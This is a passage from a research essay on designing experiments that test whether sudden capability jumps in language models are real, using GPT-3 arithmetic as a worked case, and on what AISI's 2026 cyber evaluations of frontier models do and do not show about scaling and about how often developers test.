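Branching earlier makes the branches more independent but saves less compute. Ten branches use as much compute as 1.9 full runs if they separate nine tenths of the way through training, and as much as 9.1 if they separate after one tenth. Late branches can still help show when chance settles the outcome. If branches from one checkpoint end in both success and failure, while those from a later checkpoint all end the same way, the outcome was probably settled between the two checkpoints. The partial reset that Zhao's team applied to Qwen2.5 adds more randomness than an ordinary branch, but it too starts from a single pretraining run.

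Developers can fill gaps between model sizes by removing layers from a large model or narrowing it. They then train the smaller model briefly to recover lost performance, often by having it imitate the large model's predictions. Suppose OpenAI had cut its 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 down to 48 billion and retrained it on 15 billion tokens. The retraining would have taken 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and running the large model to supply its predictions would have taken another 5.3 × 10²¹. The total is 11% of the compute for training a 48-billion-parameter model from scratch.

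The cut-down model would not be a point on the original scaling curve, because it inherits what the larger model learned. If it can add three-digit numbers, 48 billion parameters are enough to hold that ability, though a new model of the same size might still fail to learn it from text. If it cannot add, the cutting may have destroyed the skill. A success is therefore more informative, because it rules out a lack of capacity as the reason smaller models score badly. Several models cut from the same larger model all depend on its single training run, so they cannot show how often training succeeds.

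The table sets each substitute against the three shortages.

| Substitute | Extra training | Too few sizes | Too few runs | Too few checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of the last checkpoints | None | No help | Estimates small variation but misses two groups | No help |
| Public models pooled by size | None | Adds sizes but averages out jumps within families | No help | No help |
| Public models pooled by capability | None | Lines up different families but can hide a jump on many tests at once | No help | No help |
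| Existing dense suites | None | Fill gaps among small models | Three seeds can reveal common splits | Help at small sizes |
| Fine-tuning small models | Very little | Predicts where a rise begins, up to four times the compute ahead | Shows luck in fine-tuning only | No help |
| Branches with a late decay | About a third of separate runs in the example | No help | Show only the luck after the branching point | Provide finished models at many training lengths |
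| Cut-down models | About a tenth of a new run in the example | Show what a smaller model can hold, not what it can learn | No help | No help |

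## Which experiment would show whether a jump is real?

To find out whether a jump is real, a developer has to train models at sizes between those already tested, train some of them more than once, and compare the scores with predictions written down beforehand. GPT-3's three-digit addition is a good test case because the score rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion, and OpenAI trained nothing in between. Only OpenAI could add points to that curve. Another developer would first have to train its own models at 13 billion and 175 billion parameters to see whether its training recipe produces the jump at all.

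### What to decide before training

The plan should name one task and one prompt format in advance, which avoids the selection bias of searching hundreds of tasks for the steepest curve. It should also name two metrics, exact match and a continuous one. For arithmetic, the continuous metric can be the error score from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which takes the largest loss on any correct token in each answer and averages it across answers. This score separates weak models from one another. If one model gives the hardest digit a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 1%, both score near zero on exact match, but their losses are 6.9 and 4.6.

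For a model with true accuracy p, the sampling error on n test questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 37% accuracy, it is 4.8 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.1 with 2,000. Even 100 questions would be enough to separate 37% from 8% or 80%, but too few to detect the start of a rise, so 2,000 is the better choice.

The team must then say how narrow a transition has to be to count as a jump. A twofold increase in model size is a reasonable limit for a developer who doubles model size each time. To measure the width, the team also needs to know the score at which performance levels off. GPT-3's largest model scored 80%, so the team must either assume that scores would level off at 100% or train a larger model to check.

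The plan should also include a rule for deciding whether a jump is real. Huang and colleagues declare strong emergence only if three tests all give p-values below 0.01: a broken power law, a search for change points and a search for a bend in a flexible curve. This strict rule reduces false claims, but with only a few model sizes it would also reject most real jumps.

Finally, the team must choose how much data each model gets. Developers now often train every size on the same number of tokens per parameter, so a model twice as large also sees twice as much text. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show mathematically that such a design can barely separate the effects of size and data on the loss. In their experiments with about 1,900 small models, designs that varied the ratio of tokens to parameters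 more freely predicted held-out losses better in 97.3% of comparisons.

Kricheli's team offers a check that can be run before training, using only the planned ratios of tokens to parameters and a rough estimate of how fast loss falls with data. Of 24 published designs, 13 fail it. *DataDecide* fails outright because it uses a single ratio, 100 tokens per parameter, and the model ladder from Bhagia's team reaches about half the required spread. Most failures are mild, and Kricheli's team studied only loss, in models of at most 77 million parameters, so the result is more a reason to interpret those suites cautiously than to discard them.

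GPT-3's models all trained on 300 billion tokens, so they differ in size but not in the amount of training data. A new model in the size gap should also train on 300 billion tokens, and any threshold it reveals would then hold for that amount of data. To find out whether size itself matters, the team could also train a 48-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, which would take about as much compute as the 175-billion-parameter model. If this model could add and a 48-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens could not, more training would have made up for fewer parameters.

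### What each reading predicts at 48 billion parameters

The three possible explanations of the jump predict different results at 48 billion parameters, the middle of the gap on a logarithmic axis.

| Explanation | Exact match in one run | Exact match in repeated runs | Continuous metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise in every run | 37% to 47% | All close together | Intermediate in every run |
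| Fixed threshold | About 8% or about 80% | All low or all high | All poor or all good |
| Learning depends on chance | About 8% or about 80% | Some low and some high | Two clusters |

The 37% and 47% come from the two smooth curves fitted earlier to GPT-3's scores. A single run that scored in this range would be strong but not conclusive evidence for a gradual rise. Successful runs can be mediocre at small sizes and improve as models grow, so a score of 40% might be a weak success. A second and third run would show whether other seeds give the same score.

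A low or high score is less informative. It is evidence against a rise spread over a 20-fold increase in size, but it could result from a smooth curve with a narrower transition, a fixed threshold, or a lucky or unlucky run. The team should therefore repeat the run at 48 billion parameters before trying another size. It should also save checkpoints, because a failed run whose continuous score was improving rapidly at the end may only have needed more training.

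Researchers have to publish each run's score, because an average can hide a split between runs. If 40% of runs score 80% and the rest score 8%, the average is 37%, the same as the smooth logistic curve predicts.

### Halving the gap

If every run at a given size gives the same result, the quickest way to locate a threshold is to keep testing the geometric midpoint of the remaining gap. The first model has 48 billion parameters. If it fails, the next has 91 billion, and if it succeeds, the next has 25 billion. Each run reduces the gap to its square root, so the 13.5-fold gap shrinks to 3.7-fold after one run, 1.9-fold after two and 1.4-fold after three. Two runs are therefore enough to test for a twofold transition, while getting the gap below 1.1-fold would take five.

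With tokens fixed, training cost grows in proportion to model size, so the total depends on which sizes the search tests. These are four of the eight possible searches.

| Results in order | Sizes trained | Gap left at the end | Cost, where one 175B run is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, high | 48B, 25B, 18B | 13B to 18B | 0.5 |
| High, low, low | 48B, 25B, 35B | 35B to 48B | 0.6 |
| Low, high, high | 48B, 91B, 66B | 48B to 66B | 1.2 |
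| Low, low, low | 48B, 91B, 127B | 127B to 175B | 1.5 |

Researchers sometimes use the same method to find the best model size for a fixed amount of compute. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling studies, warns that this soon becomes too expensive. Searching for a single threshold costs less because three runs narrow the range so much.

No result from halving can contradict the assumption behind it. Each new model is larger than one that failed and smaller than one that succeeded. Whether each one fails or succeeds, the search ends with a failed model only slightly smaller than a successful one, and the team can report a sharp threshold.

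Suppose success is partly random, and the success rate rises from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in model size, reaching 50% at 48 billion parameters. Two teams that ran the same three-step search with different seeds would each locate a threshold to within a factor of 1.4, but they would end up with the same final gap only 18% of the time.

### How many repeats are enough?

If a share q of runs at one size learn the task, the chance that k runs all give the same result is

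q^k + (1 − q)^k.

The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q), rounded up.

| Success rate | Two runs agree | Five runs all agree | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 5 |
| 40% | 52% | 9% | 6 |
| 20% | 68% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 82% | 59% | 29 |

Two training runs that agree are very weak evidence of a fixed threshold. If 40% of runs at a given model size succeed, two runs will agree 52% of the time, while five runs will include both a success and a failure 91% of the time. If only one run in ten succeeds, or only one in ten fails, five runs will all agree more often than not, and the team needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing both outcomes.

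Twenty-nine runs with 48 billion parameters would cost as much as eight full GPT-3 runs. A team can instead combine the evidence from neighbouring sizes. Suppose that halving ends with a gap from 66 to 91 billion parameters, and that all five runs fail at the smaller size and all five succeed at the larger. The five failures alone show only that the success rate at 66 billion is probably below 45%, but the ten results together are much more informative. If the success rate took a tenfold increase in size to climb from 10% to 90%, this result would occur less than 1% of the time. If it took a twofold increase, the chance would still be only about 5%.

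Five training runs on each side of a narrow size gap are about enough to rule out a success rate that rises over more than a doubling in model size. That is too few to distinguish a perfectly fixed threshold from a success rate that rises within a factor of 1.4 in size, but few practical decisions depend on that difference.

The models at the two ends of the original gap also need repeat runs. GPT-3's 8% and 80% each came from a single run, so the jump may be the result of a lucky run at 175 billion parameters. Four more runs at 13 billion parameters would cost 30% as much as the original 175-billion run, while four more at 175 billion would cost four times as much.

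### More sizes or more repeats?

Researchers give conflicting advice on how to use a fixed number of training runs. The largest study of the question is *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* by Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025). They collected training records for 485 language models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, each predicting the loss of a large model from smaller ones. They found that loss can vary by up to about 4% between random seeds, and that one unusual run can make a prediction less accurate. In the Pythia family, for instance, including the 2.8-billion-parameter model sometimes made the prediction worse.

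They advise training more sizes instead of repeating any of them. Each new size also uses a new seed, so it adds information about the trend while reducing the effect of any one unusual run. They call five models a safe bet. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* instead repeats each size many times, with 80 to 250 seeds per size in most experiments.

The two groups want to know different things. Choshen and colleagues want to predict an average loss, which falls smoothly and varies little between runs. Their formula is

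loss = e^E + e^A / N^α + e^B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five quantities come from the fit. Three combinations of those five account for over 99% of the differences between model families, which helps to explain why so few models are enough. The five models also supply far more than five data points, because the fits use losses from checkpoints throughout each run.

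None of this applies to a task on which runs might split into two groups. When a team forecasts average loss, it can dilute an odd run by adding other model sizes. But when it tests whether a jump is due to chance, it is looking for odd runs, and single runs at different sizes can't show whether an odd one was an isolated accident or one of many.

Suppose again that the success rate rises over a tenfold range centred on 48 billion parameters. One run at each of the seven sizes in the halving scheme, from 18 to 127 billion, takes as much compute as 2.3 full runs. These runs show that chance is involved if a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded, which happens 67% of the time. Eight runs at 48 billion take slightly less compute and produce both a success and a failure 99% of the time. If the success rate at 48 billion is only 10%, the figures fall to 42% for the seven sizes and 57%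 for the eight repeats.

Repeating runs at the same size is better for detecting differences due to chance, while training models at seven sizes shows the shape of the rise, including whether it is gradual. It is best to spread the first few runs across the gap between model sizes, then repeat the sizes where the outcome seems to change.

Toxicologists have had a similar argument. They used to test a control group and three doses of a chemical, with five animals in each group. According to *Optimal experimental designs for dose–response studies with continuous endpoints* (Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider, 2014), Slob and colleagues argued for more doses with fewer animals at each, to make the study less likely to miss the important range. This works for fitting a curve through average responses. The best design depends on the study's purpose, in both toxicology and scaling research.

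### Comparing curves

Once the team has tested several model sizes in the gap, it can check whether a step or a logistic curve fits the scores better. A step has three parameters (the low score, the high score and the threshold), while a logistic curve has four (the floor, the ceiling, the midpoint and the steepness).

The most flexible candidate is the broken power law, which Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. On a plot where both axes are logarithmic, it looks like straight lines joined by bends. With one bend, the formula is

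error = a + b × N^(−c₀) × (1 + (N/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f).

Here, a is the error that remains at any size, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the slope before the bend. The bend is at size d, the slope changes there by c₁, and a smaller f makes the bend sharper. Each additional bend adds three quantities.

A curve with as many free parameters as data points can usually pass through all the points, so testing it requires at least one more.

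| Curve | Adjustable quantities | Fewest sizes for a test | Fewest sizes if floor and ceiling are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Logistic | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Power law with one bend | 6 | 7 | 4 |

The last column is lower for the broken power law because a curve that starts flat at the guessing score has a c₀ of zero, and the floor and ceiling then fix a and b. Each number is the minimum number of points needed on the rising part of the curve. Eight such points would meet the minimum for any of the three curves, but six of GPT-3's eight sizes scored below 1% on three-digit addition, so they are little help in working out the shape of the rise.

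Caballero and colleagues fitted their curve to the seven smaller GPT-3 models and used it to predict the score of the largest. The prediction worked on some tasks, but on many others they needed considerably more than seven sizes, which they attribute to variation between seeds. With only one run per size, they could not tell whether a prediction failed because of that variation or because the curve had the wrong shape. Li and colleagues found that such small samples are common. Most of the surveyed studies that stated the number of data points used fewer than 50 per fit, and some used only four.

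A curve with a bend can fit the data well even when there is no jump. Caballero and colleagues count any curve with at least one bend as emergent, which would include nearly every curve they plot. Whether there is a jump depends on how steep the curve is after the bend. GPT-3's error on three-digit addition fell from 92% to 20% across the gap in model size. If it fell evenly across the gap, the slope on logarithmic axes is about 0.6. If the whole fall happened between 66 and 91 billion parameters, the slope is 4.7. The only way to tell which happened is to test models with sizes inside the gap.

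More flexible curves nearly always fit the data better, so the fair way to compare curves is by how well they predict model sizes left out of the fit. To choose the number of bends, Caballero's team sets aside the largest few models, fits curves with different numbers of bends to the rest, and keeps the curve that best predicts the largest models' results. When the team tested forecasts for larger training sets rather than larger models, the broken power law beat four simpler formulas on 75% of the language tasks.

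For a suspected jump, the most useful model to hold out is one inside the gap, because the smooth curves and the step predict very different results there, even though they can agree almost perfectly at both ends. The held-out size should be trained at least a few times, since one unlucky run could make the wrong curve fit better. Choshen's team found that leaving out each model in turn did not reveal which ones were unusual.

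Holding out only the largest models is less informative, because a flat stretch can mean either that performance has levelled off for good or that the steep part has not yet begun, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out.

An experiment by Caballero and colleagues shows that extra repeats do not remove this ambiguity. They trained a one-layer network on four-digit addition with training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples, and averaged more than 1,000 seeds at every point. The curve bent sharply at about 415 examples. To predict the rest of the curve, they needed points from at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the number at the bend. In a noiseless simulation, they still needed points up to 415, so even an unlimited number of small runs could not have predicted the curve beyond a sharp bend.

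Each point is an average, so that experiment can't show whether individual networks all improved gradually or split into two groups. If they split, none of the three curves describes individual scores, and the team should fit one curve to the success rate and another to the scores of the successful networks.

### Where to place the sizes

Choshen and colleagues leave open how best to space model sizes. Toxicologists have a partial answer, because they fit the same logistic curve to responses plotted against the logarithm of a dose. To estimate all four of the curve's parameters as precisely as possible, the best design uses only four doses, with a quarter of the observations at each. Two are the lowest and highest doses available, which show where the floor and ceiling are. The other two are near the start and end of the steep part, where the curve has completed about 26% and 74% of its rise.

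For the logistic curve through GPT-3's addition scores, those two sizes are 33 billion and 139 billion parameters. But this calculation assumes that scores follow the curve, which is what the experiment is supposed to test. If scores instead jump at a single size, models at these two sizes would only place the jump within a fourfold range.

Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2026), in *Simple, robust and near optimal designs*, measured how quickly such a design loses efficiency when the guess is wrong. With a midpoint 6.4 times too low and a slope off by a factor of 1.6, its efficiency falls below 30%, so it needs more than three times as many observations as the best design. They recommend ten doses instead. Eight are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis around the expected midpoint, with 7.6% of the observations each, and the lowest and highest possible doses get 19.6% each. This design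 loses 13% in efficiency if the guess is right, but its efficiency averages 73% over a wide range of wrong guesses, compared with 47% for the four-dose design.

The eight middle doses, scaled to the GPT-3 curve, correspond to models of about 6, 12, 24, 48, 96, 190, 380 and 760 billion parameters, each about twice the size of the one before. The first six are close to the sizes OpenAI would have had if it had continued the spacing of its smaller models up to 175 billion. So the recommendation for GPT-3 is mostly to fill the gap evenly.

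The analogy with dose-response designs fails for the largest models, because those designs treat every observation as equally expensive, while a model with 760 billion parameters would cost over four times as much as the 175-billion one. It would make sense for a developer to test only one size above 175 billion, to check whether performance levels off, and spend the rest of the budget on sizes inside the gap.

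All the recommended designs also perform poorly when the curve is very steep, which is the case that matters most here. If the midpoint is very uncertain, Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider suggest running a pilot study first. The halving search can serve as that pilot, and the repeats can then go around the gap it finds. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider also advise making at least two or three observations at every dose in case one goes wrong. In a scaling study, each observation is a whole training run, no matter how many questions the model answers.

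### Three budgets

A small laboratory with a few graphics chips can't test GPT-3's jump, but it can settle questions about small networks, such as whether an unsuitable learning rate caused the success rate on the counting task to fall. Training the eight widths in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* with three learning rates, and 29 seeds for each combination, would take 696 runs of at most two hours, or up to about 1,400 GPU-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, that would cost up to $2,100 to $4,200. If the dip disappears when each width has its best learning rate, the larger networks were not inherently less reliable. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about models that learn from ordinary text.

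A university cluster can repeat real pretraining runs for small models. All ten Pythia runs with 160 million parameters learned to copy, while some smaller ones never did. Training 29 models with 70 million parameters and 29 with about 106 million, halfway to 160 million on a logarithmic scale, could show whether the success rate climbs gradually with size or jumps at a narrow threshold. This would take at most 45,000 GPU-hours, or $67,000 to $134,000, about as much as the 45 PolyPythias runs. The models would be far too small to test three-digit addition or MMLU.

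A frontier developer could settle the GPT-3 case by training five models at each of three sizes, chosen by repeatedly halving the gap, and four more at each end of it. This would show whether the rise is gradual, whether results split among runs of the same size, and whether the change happens within a factor of 1.4 in size. At the $710,000 estimated earlier for one full run on newer chips, the runs inside the gap would cost $1.8 million to $5.4 million and those at the ends another $3 million. The total of $5 million to $8 million is at most 0.2% of what OpenAI is thought to have spent on research and development compute in 2024. The same design costs seven to twelve times as much as the largest run it studies, so it would cost $700 million to $1.2 billion for a new model whose final run cost $100 million.

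## What can a single new frontier model show about a jump?

A single new frontier model can show that a capability exists, but not how it depends on scale. The GPT-3 family had eight sizes trained on the same amount of text. But developers of the newest models usually publish results for one training run per model and keep the model's size secret. They also change the data and training methods between releases. Plots of these models therefore show release dates instead of sizes on the horizontal axis. Outsiders can't work out the size gap between two neighbouring models, so they can't set any limit on the transition width.

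A rise in test scores between two releases may not come from scale alone, because developers may also have improved their training methods. They sometimes combine the two changes into one quantity, effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. On a logarithmic scale, half of that growth comes from better methods, and a higher test score at the end of the year could be due to either half.

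### The Mythos Preview tests

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

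Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint each had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, which makes the comparison fair. Unequal budgets would have distorted it, because *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used during an attempt, with no plateau.

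Like exact match, counting only completed attacks makes the improvement look more sudden than counting steps does. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that an attempt ends at the first failure. If a model passes each step with probability p, then

average number of steps = p × (1 − p³²) / (1 − p), and chance of finishing = p³².

Averages of 16 and 22 steps correspond to a success rate per step, p, of 95.3% and 97.6%. The failure rate per step falls by about half, from 4.7% to 2.4%, and the predicted chance of finishing rises from 22% to 46%. Both models finished less often than predicted, as they would if the later steps were harder than average.

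### Ten attempts by one trained model

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. The table shows exact 95% confidence intervals. If the model's true success rate were at either end of an interval, a result at least as extreme as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. An interval for zero successes has only an upper end.

| Model | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the true success rate |
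|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The difference between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints could easily be chance. If we split their nine successes and eleven failures at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by at least three successes 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. Even the difference between Opus 4.6 and the first checkpoint is inconclusive if we count only finished attacks, since chance would produce one at least that large 21% of the time. For Opus 4.6 and the newer checkpoint, chance would produce the observed difference or a larger one 1% of the time.

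More attempts would narrow these intervals, but only another frontier training run could begin to show what the recipe usually produces. Suppose that repeated training runs would give models with an average success rate of 30% and a standard deviation of 15 points between models. If a team trains m models and gives each one a attempts, the standard error of its estimate of that average is

√(0.15² / m + (0.3 × 0.7 − 0.15²) / (m × a)).

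| Training runs | Attempts per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 15 points |
| 10 | 1 | 14 points |
| 10 | 10 | 6 points |

Ten models with one attempt each would be slightly more informative about the recipe than one model with a thousand attempts. Nobody could estimate the 15 points from a single training run.

AISI describes the newer checkpoint as a later iteration of the same model, so it doesn't count as a second training run. But if its improvement is real, extra parameters probably didn't cause it, because checkpoints of one model normally have the same size.

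GPT-5.5 is better evidence against luck because it came from a separate training run by another developer and also finished in 3 of 10 attempts. If Mythos Preview was a lucky run, OpenAI must have had similar luck at about the same time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the gains were not limited to one model family. However, the two models differ in their data and methods, so their results can't be combined to estimate how often either training recipe would succeed.

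### An isolated break or a faster trend?

AISI also estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was too early to tell whether they marked a new trend.

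The February estimate is fairly robust, because it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. The position of the two newest models is much less certain. The tests include just six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. The tests therefore show that both models can handle long tasks, but not how long a task must be before they start to fail.

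Even exact task lengths for two models released so close together could not distinguish a single jump from faster growth. Suppose task length jumps once, then either goes back to doubling every 4.7 months or starts doubling every 3 months. The two forecasts differ by only 29% after three months, but by a factor of 2.7 after a year.

Later tests have made an isolated break less likely. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a harder simulated network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI now calls the progress since April "striking"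 and sees no evidence that it will slow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

These are strong signs of continued rapid progress, but they don't add points to the April curve. Zero Energy is a different test, and the published results cover only OpenAI models, so nobody can place Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 on the same scale. A setup error also gave the models more access than AISI had intended, which may have made the test easier. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, the error doesn't explain why that model failed and the others succeeded.

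The change from no successes to only successes also exaggerates the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The newer model is clearly better, but the older one already had some of the ability. The security company Irregular tested both on sets of separate challenges, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

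### How often developers test

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions each capability requires. Some early frameworks required new tests whenever effective compute had grown twofold or fourfold. Others set a time interval between tests, which is easier to check but can cover very different amounts of progress.

Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval between tests. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its latest tests were three days late. It extended the interval to six months so that its teams would not have to rush to get the best performance out of a model. Version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

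The next table converts time into effective compute, using the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's example. It then applies the earlier gap formula to an ability whose score rises from 10% to 90% as effective compute grows tenfold.

| Time between tests | Growth in effective compute | Largest share of the rise between two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 26% |
| 3.8 months | 2-fold | 32% |
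| 6 months | 3-fold | 48% |
| 7.6 months | 4-fold | 58% |
| 6 months, if progress is twice as fast | 9-fold | 78% |

If the ability grows gradually in every run, testing at each doubling of effective compute will detect it partway through its rise at least three times. Testing at each fourfold increase will do so once or twice. Testing every six months gives less warning as progress speeds up, which is when developers most need it.

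If an ability has a fixed threshold, the last test below that threshold may show no sign of it. Frequent testing then limits how long the ability goes unnoticed, but the scores can't give advance warning.

When learning an ability depends on chance, a test shows whether that model has the ability, but the result may not hold for the next training run. If 30% of runs produce a model with a dangerous skill, the first model has a 70% chance of lacking it, and a second run of the same recipe could still produce one that has it. Every newly trained model therefore needs its own test, even if effective compute has hardly grown.

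Testing at long intervals can also miss changes within a single model. AISI published two reports on Mythos Preview about a month apart. Only the newer checkpoint completed a second simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that tested the first checkpoint and waited six months to test again would have missed this improvement.

Some frameworks add a safety margin to allow for progress between tests. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, because its methods could not predict capabilities with enough confidence. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

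Even when capability rises smoothly with compute, it can change a lot between one model and the next. On the tenfold-wide curve in the table, a sixfold increase in effective compute takes a model from 10% of the rise to 77%. Anthropic has also become more cautious about sudden changes. In its analysis of misaligned models, the company's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

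### Acting on one model, forecasting the next

A developer doesn't need to know what caused a jump before responding to it. Even if a dangerous skill appears in only one training run out of ten, the company can copy that one model as often as it likes, and so can anyone who steals it. A modest success rate per attempt also offers little protection. If a user can retry and the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

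OpenAI acted on this kind of evidence with GPT-6 Astra. It concluded that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. The decision depended on what the model could do, so it would have been just as sensible if the ability had come from new training data, a larger model or a lucky random seed.

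Forecasting requires more evidence because it depends on the rate of progress as well as the latest level. A government deciding how quickly to strengthen its networks would prepare differently for a single leap than for a permanently shorter doubling time. Anthropic sets a demanding standard for a similar judgment, whether AI has doubled the rate of AI progress. It compares the current rate with the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations.

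Developers could supply some of the missing data points without training new models. If they have kept smaller pilot models and earlier checkpoints from the same training recipe, they can run the same test on them and publish the average number of completed steps along with the number of finished attacks. Even if none of these models finishes an attack, their step counts could show whether the improvement began before the final model.
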